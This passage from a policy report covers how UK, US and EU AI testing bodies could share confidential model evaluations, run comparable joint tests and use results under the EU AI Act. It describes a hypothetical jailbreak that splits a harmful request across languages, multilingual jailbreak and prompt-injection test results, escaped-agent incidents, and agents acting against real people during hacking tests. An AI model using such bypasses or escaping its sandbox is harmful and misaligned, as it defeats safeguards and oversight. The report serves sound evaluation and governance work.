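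Thurnherr's two questions can still be used to decide whether to share the benchmark. The US government believes a leak would harm national security, so the benchmark stays out of the Network. But sorting information by type no longer works, because "evaluation standards" now covers both an open draft on measuring uplift and a secret threshold for hacking. Sorting by subject as well would fix this. Standards for testing chemistry risks could remain open to all members, while American hacking thresholds would be shared only with selected allies or with nobody.

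The proposal also assumes that the institutes decide what to share, which is now doubtful for the American institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would now answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. CAISSI's staff might want to discuss a result with the AI Office but lack the authority to do so.

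Developers may now know more about American assessments than allied governments do. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may assess their own models against the classified benchmark. A company could therefore know that its model had crossed the American threshold while the AI Office, which supervises the model in Europe, did not. If the AI Office formally requested this information, the company might be unable to provide it without breaking American secrecy law.

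The proposal still works reasonably well for the United Kingdom and for American work outside hacking. The EU should plan on receiving, at most, the methods used in American hacking tests.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

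These duties cover whatever the AI Office obtains in its work, so they should also protect findings from UK AISI. But they would not give UK AISI control over how those findings are shared afterward. In some law-enforcement and border cases, the article requires the Commission to consult a national authority before disclosing information that authority supplied. Foreign bodies have no such right under the article, so UK AISI would need a written promise that the AI Office will ask it before passing a finding to member states.

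Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, and they must respect any relevant trade or other international agreements.

UK AISI and CAISI do not fit this wording well. According to Thurnherr and colleagues' comparison of UK AISI with the AI Office, UK AISI neither supervises the application of rules nor investigates infringements. NIST's *Super intelligence* page describes CAISI's work in this field as research, testing, guidelines and standards.

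The Act does not define "regulatory authority", so the Commission could argue that the term includes testing institutes. The paragraph is meant to protect secrets, and a testing institute can do that as well as a regulator. A narrower reading would also leave the AI Office without an obvious counterpart in Britain, where no regulator supervises frontier models specifically.

The narrow reading is still stronger. EU drafters had a wider phrase available, since the Commission's proposal for the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), a law on the security of digital products, allowed exchanges with "relevant authorities" of other countries. The AI Act's phrase matches the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, a field in which the foreign counterpart is usually a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. *Recital 167* of the AI Act, which explains its secrecy rules, mentions cooperation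 between EU and national authorities but not with foreign ones. A developer whose trade secrets the Commission had sent to UK AISI would therefore have a reasonable case in court.

Confidentiality is mainly a problem for information the AI Office sends abroad. UK AISI needs permission under British law and its own contracts to send a finding, but Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not stop the AI Office from receiving it. The AI Office might then be unable to send anything confidential back, and UK AISI would soon become less willing to share.

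The simplest solution is to ask the developer, since a company can agree to let the Commission share the company's secrets. Short warnings may also be possible, because paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders, but it would be a weak basis for sending a full test report. In the longer run, lawmakers could change "regulatory" to "relevant", as in the cybersecurity proposal.

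### Classified information

The EU has four levels of classified information, from Restricted to Top Secret. Officials may see this information only if they need it for their work, and they also need a security clearance for anything above Restricted. An AI Office evaluator without a clearance could not read a British finding marked Secret, even if they understood the model better than any of their colleagues.

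The EU has agreements on protecting classified information with both the United States, signed in 2007, and the UK, concluded alongside the trade deal of December 2020. The recipient must protect the information and get the sender's consent before passing it on, but neither agreement obliges anyone to release anything. Canada and the UK plan to share their sensitive reports on AI through Five Eyes channels, and the 2020 agreement gives the EU an alternative.

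These agreements are less useful for ordinary test results, which are usually commercially confidential rather than classified. However, the 2020 agreement treats the British marking "Official-Sensitive" as equivalent to the EU's lowest classification level. British officials could therefore give a finding that marking and send it under the agreement, but UK AISI would still be bound by its contract with the developer.

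Classified findings are hard for a regulator to use because a company facing a fine is normally entitled to see the evidence against it. Such findings may be most useful for helping the regulator decide what to test next.

### What developers would have to allow

Contracts will probably prevent more information from being shared than secrecy laws will. Even the US-UK memorandum makes information sharing subject to contracts. Detailed testing contracts are seldom public, but Executive Order 14409 gives some idea of their terms. It makes the US government's own early access subject to intellectual property protections, limits on use and nondisclosure terms.

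A developer that lets UK AISI test a model has not necessarily agreed to let the institute share its findings with the Commission. UK AISI would need a contract clause that names the AI Office and specifies what information the office may receive, when and for what purpose. The best time to ask for this clause is when the contract comes up for renewal, because a developer is much less likely to agree in the middle of a test, after evaluators have found something embarrassing.

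### Why a regulator is a difficult partner

Thurnherr's paper is about the danger of secrets leaking. With the AI Office, a developer also has to worry that a finding could lead to a fine even if it never leaks.

Good testing depends on help from developers that is hard to demand in advance. A developer may give UK AISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards, let testers talk to its engineers, or mention that one filter has been unreliable. If each of these could help start an EU case, the company's lawyers will advise giving less. The company would then offer a shorter test, discuss problems only by phone and answer only the questions UK AISI asked. It might still call this cooperation, and UK AISI might not notice what it was no longer getting.

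Suppose, with invented numbers, that UK AISI finds ten serious weaknesses a year and doesn't tell the AI Office about any of them. It then agrees to share everything, developers become more guarded, and it finds only six. The agreement looks like a success to the AI Office, which now knows about six weaknesses instead of none. But four weaknesses that developers would have repaired remain in models used worldwide, including in Europe.

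The drop might be smaller than that. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must already hand over available outside reports, so it can't count on hiding a written British report for long. It also has reason to want weaknesses found early, because after a public failure it could lose customers as well as be fined.

There is little evidence on how developers would react if UK AISI and the AI Office shared confidential results, because the two have no known arrangement for doing so. The closest case gives developers some reason to be careful. After OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents following the summer's escaped-agent incidents, the AI Office formally requested more. The AI Office was doing its job, but a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that voluntary disclosure makes compulsory requests more likely.

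Anthropic eventually gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to a Mythos model. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at about three months. ENISA has no enforcement powers and can't fine Anthropic, which may have helped, though the agency's work defending networks is reason enough for a company to give it a model that can hack.

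### Ways to reassure developers

The Commission could give foreign findings to a separate team that does not work on enforcement. EU aviation law similarly keeps accident investigators independent of the authorities that assign blame. A separate team could look for patterns and help developers fix flaws, but the AI Office would be splitting an already small unit. Its enforcement staff might spend weeks looking for a flaw that the other team already understood. Developers might not trust the separation, since both teams would ultimately answer to the same Commission. Placing the team in the planned EU evaluation capacity would be more convincing.

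Another option is to limit how the AI Office may use a finding. The Commission could promise not to use a UK AISI report as evidence, while remaining free to investigate the model itself. The Commission would give up little by doing so, but the promise would barely protect the developer, because an investigator who knows where the weakness is can quickly find it again. Developers would be much safer if the promise also ruled out investigations prompted by the report, but a company could then protect itself from a fine by showing every known problem to UK AISI first.

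A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. The AI Office could agree that for a set period, such as 30 days, it would use a finding only to check the company's repair. After that, it could investigate as usual. The protection would end early if the company had hidden the problem or if people were already exploiting it.

Developer consent is the easiest option to defend legally. Competition authorities already ask merging companies for waivers so that they can discuss confidential information with their counterparts abroad. Merging companies usually want a quick decision, but a developer whose model has a serious weakness may prefer a slow one. If UK AISI had to ask about each finding separately, the AI Office would mostly hear about the minor ones. Developers should therefore consent in advance to sharing whole categories of findings, such as all safeguard weaknesses they have repaired.

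UK AISI could also share only aggregate results, such as that the same trick worked on four of the six models it had tested. The AI Office would then know what to look for but not which company to contact. There are so few frontier developers that the AI Office could sometimes guess the names, so UK AISI might have to test more models before sharing results.

Aggregate results are the best place to start because sharing them strains developers' trust the least. Developers could then consent in advance to sharing information about weaknesses they have repaired, with the 30-day limit applying to those they have not yet repaired. The AI Office would give up some speed in enforcement in exchange for learning about problems it might otherwise never have known to look for.

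### One finding on its way to Brussels

In a hypothetical case, UK AISI is testing an American model two weeks before launch. Its evaluators find that they can get instructions for damaging a water-treatment system by splitting the request into harmless-looking questions in several languages. This method works in 18 of 20 attempts. UK AISI tells the developer the same day, because only the developer can fix the model.

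Before contacting the AI Office, UK AISI separates the finding into parts. The general idea of splitting a request across languages counts as a method, the exact questions as a safeguard weakness, and the 18 successes as a result for a named model. UK AISI removes the developer's explanation of how its filter works, because it is a trade secret that the AI Office doesn't need.

British security officials then check whether any of the material should be classified. If they mark the instructions Secret, only cleared staff can receive them under the 2020 agreement. They may decide that the instructions should stay in London and that the rest is unclassified.

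Next, UK AISI checks its contract, which does not mention the AI Office, so it asks the developer for consent to share. The developer may want to consult the US government first if that government is also reviewing the model. With ten days left before launch, the developer agrees that UK AISI can describe the general technique without naming the model, and send the details once a fix is in place.

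UK AISI sends a one-page warning that day. The AI Office can immediately test whether the trick works on models already on sale in Europe, which may be the most valuable result of the exchange.

The developer repairs its filter, and UK AISI's success rate falls to 2 in 20. Before the AI Office receives the details, it and UK AISI agree in writing who will see them, what the AI Office may use them for and when it will delete them. The AI Office also accepts the 30-day limit. It receives the questions and both success rates on launch day, when the model also goes on sale in the EU.

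The AI Office's evaluators repeat the test on the public version, adding Spanish and Polish, and succeed in 7 of 20 attempts. The AI Office now has its own result on a model it supervises. It asks the developer for a better fix and, because of the time limit, waits before opening an investigation.

UK AISI would like to know about the Spanish and Polish failures, since the same filter protects British users. Under the narrow reading of Article 78, the AI Office can't share the confidential details without asking the developer again. If the original consent had covered sharing in both directions, UK AISI could have started retesting that afternoon.

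## Running joint tests whose results can be compared

In the invented water-treatment case, UK AISI's trick worked in 2 of 20 attempts after the developer's repair, while the AI Office's version worked in 7 of 20. The filter may be weaker in Spanish and Polish, but the AI Office may instead have used different settings or a stricter grader, or had an unlucky run. To tell these explanations apart, the two bodies would have had to agree on how to run and score the test before either started.

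Members of the Network have practised joint testing in three exercises since 2024, and Singapore and South Korea have run another between themselves. The participants wanted to learn about testing more than about the models, and their disagreements were the most useful results.

### The steps of a joint test

The participants start with a risk, such as AI-assisted hacking, and narrow it to something they can count. For example, they could count how many of 40 hacking puzzles a model solves in ten attempts each. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guide that the Network (NAAIMES) completed in July 2026, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they choose a test.

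Next, the institutes choose a model and have to make sure that every site tests the same one. Companies that host open models sometimes run them in a compressed form or limit how much text they accept. Two institutes that rent the same model from different hosts may therefore be testing versions that differ in ability.

Whether every site needs identical prompts and tools depends on what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to it, because wording that suits one model may hold another back. The grading should stay the same either way. Adapting prompts also tempts evaluators to tune them on the questions used for the final score, so NAAIMES recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.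 Evaluators should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning.

The sampling rules cover the model's temperature (a setting for how random its answers are), the number of attempts, and the limit on tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The scoring rules turn the attempts into a result. A model that solves a puzzle once in ten tries scores 10 percent if the evaluators average the attempts, and 100 percent if one success is enough. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that in the 2025 exercise on AI agents, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of 79 hacking tasks, and another did so in 39, so switching between these two scoring rules would have changed their scores a great deal.

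Each site then does a small trial run, fixes what breaks, and runs the full test. It logs every prompt, answer, tool call and grader's verdict so that the sites can compare what happened as well as the final percentages. When they publish, the sites should report the number of attempts and the uncertainty along with the score. NAAIMES regards it as best practice to agree on the experiments and the outline of the results before getting the model. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder for a team to pick the settings it likes after seeing the scores.

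### The exercises so far

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, a public model from Meta, and their experts met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes only wanted to try out the process.

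The teams' scores differed even on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Singapore got 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that the gap arose because their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and gave the model different amounts of room to reason. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

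No bug caused the gap in scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The UK gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time improving its instructions and got 82.7. All three scores were correct, but a government that saw only one could easily misjudge the model.

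The next exercise tested whether safeguards hold in different languages, and the Network presented its first results in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two public models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. People who knew each language well then checked the automatic grading.

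On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Answers on privacy were worse in English than in other languages, which surprised the evaluators.

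The UK led a separate hacking strand. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, with ten attempts per puzzle in both English and Korean, for 800 samples in total. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives these sample sizes but no scores.

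The agent exercise of July 2025 was the largest. In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but either the agent had to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was vague enough that the agent could send private data to the wrong person by mistake. The stronger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 14 to 35 percent. Seah and colleagues do not name the stronger, closed-weight model, but they cite its developer's statement about languages, which suggests that it was already on the market.

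UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the hacking strand on two open models, labelled E and F. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. The models had ten attempts at each task, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of benchmark affected the results most. In runs with the standard prompt at a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5 percent of Intercode and 10.5 percent of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5 and 8.2 percent.

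The Network does not appear to have published another exercise by its wider membership since then. But in June 2026, Singapore and South Korea published a test of whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 scenarios and three models, with each combination run ten times at each site. The two institutes shared the scenarios, the grading criteria and the grading model, but deliberately built their test systems separately.

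The two institutes' scores differed. On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B completed 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's system without a mistake, and 21 of 60 in Korea's. On Korea's six scenarios, Model A met the smallest share of the correctness criteria in Singapore and the largest share in Korea. A buyer looking for the most competent agent could therefore have received opposite advice from the two institutes.

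| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | EU part | US part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | One public model | US, UK, Singapore | Ran no tests | One of three leaders |
| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Two public models | Singapore, Australia, Japan; UK for hacking | Participant; input and analysis for hacking | Input and analysis for hacking |
| Agents, July 2025 | One closed and one open model; two open models for hacking | Singapore; UK, AI Office and Australia for hacking | Ran hacking tests | Not a listed participant |
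| Singapore–Korea, June 2026 | Two closed models and one open model, all available through APIs | Singapore, South Korea | None | None |

The United States was only partly absent from the July 2025 exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it as a participant, but the evaluators used a version of Cybench that the US centre had written. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists the United States as attending the Network meeting that accompanied the results. American evaluators may therefore remain useful to a joint test that their government does not join.

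### Why two sites get different scores

Tests for agents are harder to translate than tests for chatbots, because the translators also have to deal with the code of the agent's tools. If they change a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool fails. The participants in the agent exercise had to keep about 1,000 translated tools consistent, and some errors got through.

Such errors can make a model look safe. The weaker agent protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators concluded that it was less able to use its tools in Farsi, so it often left harmful tasks half finished. They expect agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as they get better at the language.

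Laws and customs also differ between places that share a language. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some prompts about illegal acts no longer made sense under Canadian law. The AI Office would face the same problem with German in Germany and Austria, or French in France and Belgium.

Automated graders cause larger disagreements. In the language exercise, the grading model's judgments differed from those of human annotators on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones. A common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Agents' work was harder to grade, and the judgments of the better of two grading models differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language. Both models were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin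 they were stricter than people.

The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Annotators disagreed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When a case was unclear, some marked it as impossible to judge while others still chose pass or fail. Sites can settle many such cases before the run, but only if they go through the tasks together.

The test environment also affects results. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in it, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 40 percent of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave the file name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A better agent might have guessed the right name, so the task was still possible, but the fault probably lowered the scores.

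In the Singapore–Korea exercise, a separate model simulated the user and sometimes invented facts that sent the agent in the wrong direction. The two systems also stopped long runs by different rules. Singapore's cut off 17 of 180 runs of the Korean scenarios and left them out of the scores, while Korea's cut off none. Some of Korea's agents did not get far enough for the evaluators to test their safety, since an agent that never writes an email, for example, cannot leak anything in it. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, the grader could not apply 37 of 290 safety criteria in Korea's system, compared with 6 of 290 in Singapore's.

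Token limits and temperature had less predictable effects. Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. It had mostly been repeating itself. Its score fell at high temperatures, while Model F's hardly changed, possibly because F's other settings already restricted its choice of words. Evaluators who fix one temperature for every model may therefore handicap some of them.

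Some discrepancies arise only in the write-up. The agent report's closing list of lessons swaps Models E and F when it describes the effect of temperature. The French chapter gives the stronger agent's overall pass rate in English as 60 percent, and the Canadian chapter gives it as 57.1 percent. These slips are small, but an outside reader could mistake them for a disagreement between institutes.

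### What shared software can fix

UK AISI's Inspect handles the parts of a test that every institute would otherwise have to program for itself. It sends prompts to different companies' models in a standard form, deals with errors, and records each message and tool call in logs that other Inspect users can open. If two sites run the same test in Inspect with the same settings, they can rule out many of the small programming differences that spoiled the mathematics scores in the pilot.

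The pilot used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's equivalent. For the hacking strand presented in Paris, the members agreed on Inspect and the prompts at the start, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that this sped up the review. The time saved would matter more in pre-release testing, where evaluators may have only two weeks.

Inspect does not ensure that prompts are well translated or that graders are strict enough. It also reproduces errors in shared tasks. If three institutes run a task with the wrong file name, all three will get the same low score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A joint exercise should therefore run some tests twice, once with common code to check that the sites can reproduce each other's results, and once with separately built systems to find out how much the results depend on the code. Korea built its system on Inspect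 and Singapore used its own, which is how they discovered that their scores depended on more than the scenarios and the grader.

### When a gap may be chance

Suppose two institutes each send 200 prompts to the same model. The first finds 24 unsafe answers (12 percent) and the second finds 36 (18 percent). This 6-point difference is not enough to conclude that either institute made a mistake.

But each institute has only a sample of the prompts it could have sent, and another 200 would have given a slightly different count. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for this reason alone. For two separate samples, it is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share of unsafe answers and n the number of prompts:

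√(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) = √(0.000528 + 0.000738) ≈ 0.036

The standard error is therefore about 3.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the observed gap, from about −1 to +13 points. This range includes zero, so the data are compatible with no real difference. If both institutes had the same underlying rate, they would see a gap of at least 6 points about 9 times in 100. Each institute would need about 550 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

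The calculation changes if both institutes use the same 200 prompts, because they can then compare the answers one by one. Suppose 20 prompts produced unsafe answers at both sites, 4 only at the first and 16 only at the second. The totals are still 24 and 36, but the sites differ on 20 prompts. If chance alone decided which site gave the unsafe answer to each of those, a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1 time in 100. The institutes should then look for a cause, starting with their own settings and graders, since the model is the same.

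Neither calculation allows for grading errors. In the agent exercise, graders disagreed with people on at least 15 percent of answers in every language. A 15 percent rate would affect 30 answers out of 200, while the two institutes' totals differ by only 12. More prompts would not solve this, so people would have to check a sample of the grades.

By the same arithmetic, Model B's 35 and 21 flawless runs out of 60 in the Singapore–Korea test are 23 percentage points apart, with a standard error of about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap taken alone. However, Baek and colleagues report six such comparisons, and the other five gaps are all under 5 points. Across six comparisons, chance would produce a gap as large as Model B's roughly one time in twenty. The separate systems probably affected Model B's results, but the evidence is weaker than that gap alone suggests.

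### What the members have agreed on paper

At its first meeting in November 2024, the Network endorsed a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the AI Office coordinated it with the UK. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out six qualities that an assessment should have:

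- **Actionable:** it helps people decide what to do, for example by comparing the risk with a limit they set in advance.
- **Transparent:** it explains its methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrets allow.
- **Comprehensive:** it connects test results to a broad range of real-world harms.
- **Multistakeholder:** it draws on people outside government and computer science, including those the risk may affect.
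- **Iterative:** assessors repeat it as the model changes, both before and after release.
- **Reproducible:** other evaluators can repeat the work and check it.

The statement sets no limits and leaves members free to apply assessments in line with their domestic frameworks, which is probably why ten governments could endorse it. Under it, the UK and the EU could agree that a model solves 30 percent of a hacking test but disagree about whether that is too much.

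The Network's statement of February 2026 is closer to the daily work of testing. Besides the points about purpose, repeatability and uncertainty, the members agreed that evaluators should:

- match the test to its aim, whether that is a model's best performance or its behaviour in normal use;
- check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately, including how they drew out the model's abilities;
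- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- consider different languages and cultures.

NIST calls the agreement "preliminary". The members did not agree on whether every test needs a risk model, which is an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also left open how flexible report templates should be, what to test first when money is short, and how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone.

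Some members have since proposed answers. According to the AI Security Institute, France's INESIA recommends asking first which decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests reveal something. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems.

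The July 2026 guide turns part of this into instructions, but it covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how much a model helps human users with a task. A regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons would need all three. The members plan to give agents particular attention next. Until they reach agreement, the AI Office and UK AISI would have to write their own rules for the joint tests that matter most to them.

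### What the exercises say about the AI Office

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office as contributing "deep technical expertise" to the hacking strand. The exercise does show that, by mid-2025, the Office had staff who could run AI agents on more than a hundred hacking tasks and vary the settings systematically. That was a real advance on March, when the Office had done no technical evaluations.

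It is harder to tell how good those staff were. UK AISI led the strand and supplied a statistical method for the analysis, and the exercise used an American version of Cybench. Seah and colleagues group the results by model and setting, not by institute, so readers cannot compare the AI Office's scores with the UK's or Australia's. The exercise also did not test whether the Office could design a hacking test from scratch or get the best performance out of a frontier model. The two models solved only about a tenth of Cybench, and current frontier models are far more capable.

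None of the exercises shows whether the AI Office could do confidential work before a model is released. The models were already available, so nobody had to negotiate with a developer, protect an unreleased product or finish before a launch date. The evaluators could share everything they found. In the pilot, the institutes solved the mathematics problem by exchanging their code and output logs. With an unreleased model, the same exchange might need the developer's consent. Weekly meetings would also be too slow if the test lasted only ten working days.

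The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* mentions sharing results from members' domestic work as well as joint exercises. The published exercises are not evidence that members can share confidential results.

The AI Office could fill some of these gaps without waiting for a developer. It could propose an exercise in which it and UK AISI each build their own test system and publish their scores side by side. Languages would be a natural subject, because the Network's exercises have tested how safely models behave in only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. The Office is better placed than any foreign partner to find people who can check answers in the other 22, such as German, Polish or Greek.

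The two bodies could then rehearse a confidential test on a public model. They would treat the model as secret, limit access to named staff, keep the logs on secure machines, and finish within ten working days. UK AISI could play the developer and refuse some requests for information. A leak or a missed deadline would do no harm in a rehearsal, and the Office would have something concrete to show the next company it asked for early access.

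## Using shared test results under EU law and standards

A developer may include a foreign test report in the documents it files with the AI Office when it puts a model on the EU market, or UK AISI may send the report to the AI Office directly. Neither kind of report settles whether the developer has complied with the AI Act. A report filed by the developer is part of its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can accept that case or ask for more information. A report from UK AISI has no formal status under the Act, but the AI Office could use it to decide which documents to request or which tests to run.

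### What developers have to test and report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders. The article does not require an outside tester, so a provider that did all its own testing could satisfy the wording.

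Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to their own teams. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the whole process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one. In that case, it must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

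The developer has to give evaluators enough access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods.

The developer puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can file an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report. In the report, the developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and how it scored its tests. It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can check some of the scoring itself.

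Measure 7.4 requires developers to hand over external reports, but only available reports from the evaluators who tested the model under Appendix 3.5, and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If UK AISI's contract with a developer keeps a report secret, the developer may be able to leave it out. Leaving out the findings would be harder, because Measure 7.3 calls for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The developer might argue that Measure 7.3 covers only tests it organised itself.

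The Code also lets developers redact whatever their national security laws require them to. An American company would probably have to redact its score on the classified hacking benchmark, even though hacking is one of the risks the AI Office most needs to understand.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to testing.

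Euronews reported that Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. The Act still applies to non-signatories that sell in the EU, but they have to show compliance another way. The AI Office could not rely on Measure 7.4 to get a UK AISI report from Meta and would have to use its legal power to request information.

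The European Commission promises signatories of the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Regulators assume that a company following those standards complies with the Act. A signatory of the Code has no such presumption, so it could still face an investigation even with a good report from UK AISI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of following the Code when it describes it as a presumption of conformity.

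### Whether a British or American test can count

Appendix 3.5 requires an evaluator to be independent of the developer, know the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. It does not limit evaluators to European or private organisations.

UK AISI easily meets most of these conditions. The British government funds it, not developers, but its research partnerships with companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, announced in 2025 and 2026, would need a clear conflict-of-interest policy. According to the think tank CEPA, it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were gone by launch.

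In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. The Code's condition is about protecting information, and an agent that misbehaves online has not necessarily leaked any. But a developer has to explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report, and choosing UK AISI would have been awkward to explain in September.

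Time is a bigger obstacle. In the invented release timetable, foreign testers had the model for ten working days, half the Code's suggested minimum. That minimum includes time to design and adapt the tests, so UK AISI could do some of that work before the model arrived. Ten days might be enough for a hacking test it had already run on earlier models, but probably not for a new kind of test.

A British test also counts only for the risks it covers. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If UK AISI tested only for cyber offence, the developer would need other evaluators for the remaining three, unless an exception applied.

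So a UK AISI evaluation can probably count as the external evaluation, risk by risk, if the developer submits it. UK AISI might not want this, because it would be doing compliance work for American companies in the EU at the British taxpayer's expense, and developers might be more guarded if they knew its report would go to a regulator.

CAISI could also qualify under the Code's definition, which requires independence from the developer but does not mention independence from a government. Its instruction to resist burdensome foreign regulation would therefore not disqualify it. But CAISI concentrates on national security risks and has stopped publishing its research, so a developer is unlikely to have a CAISI report that it can send to EU regulators.

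Private auditors may be a more useful American source of test results. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. If these auditors test models themselves, their reports might also meet Appendix 3.5. If they only check whether a company follows its own procedures, the developer will still need a separate model evaluation. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would not be financially independent under the Code.

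### What the Commission's criteria should settle

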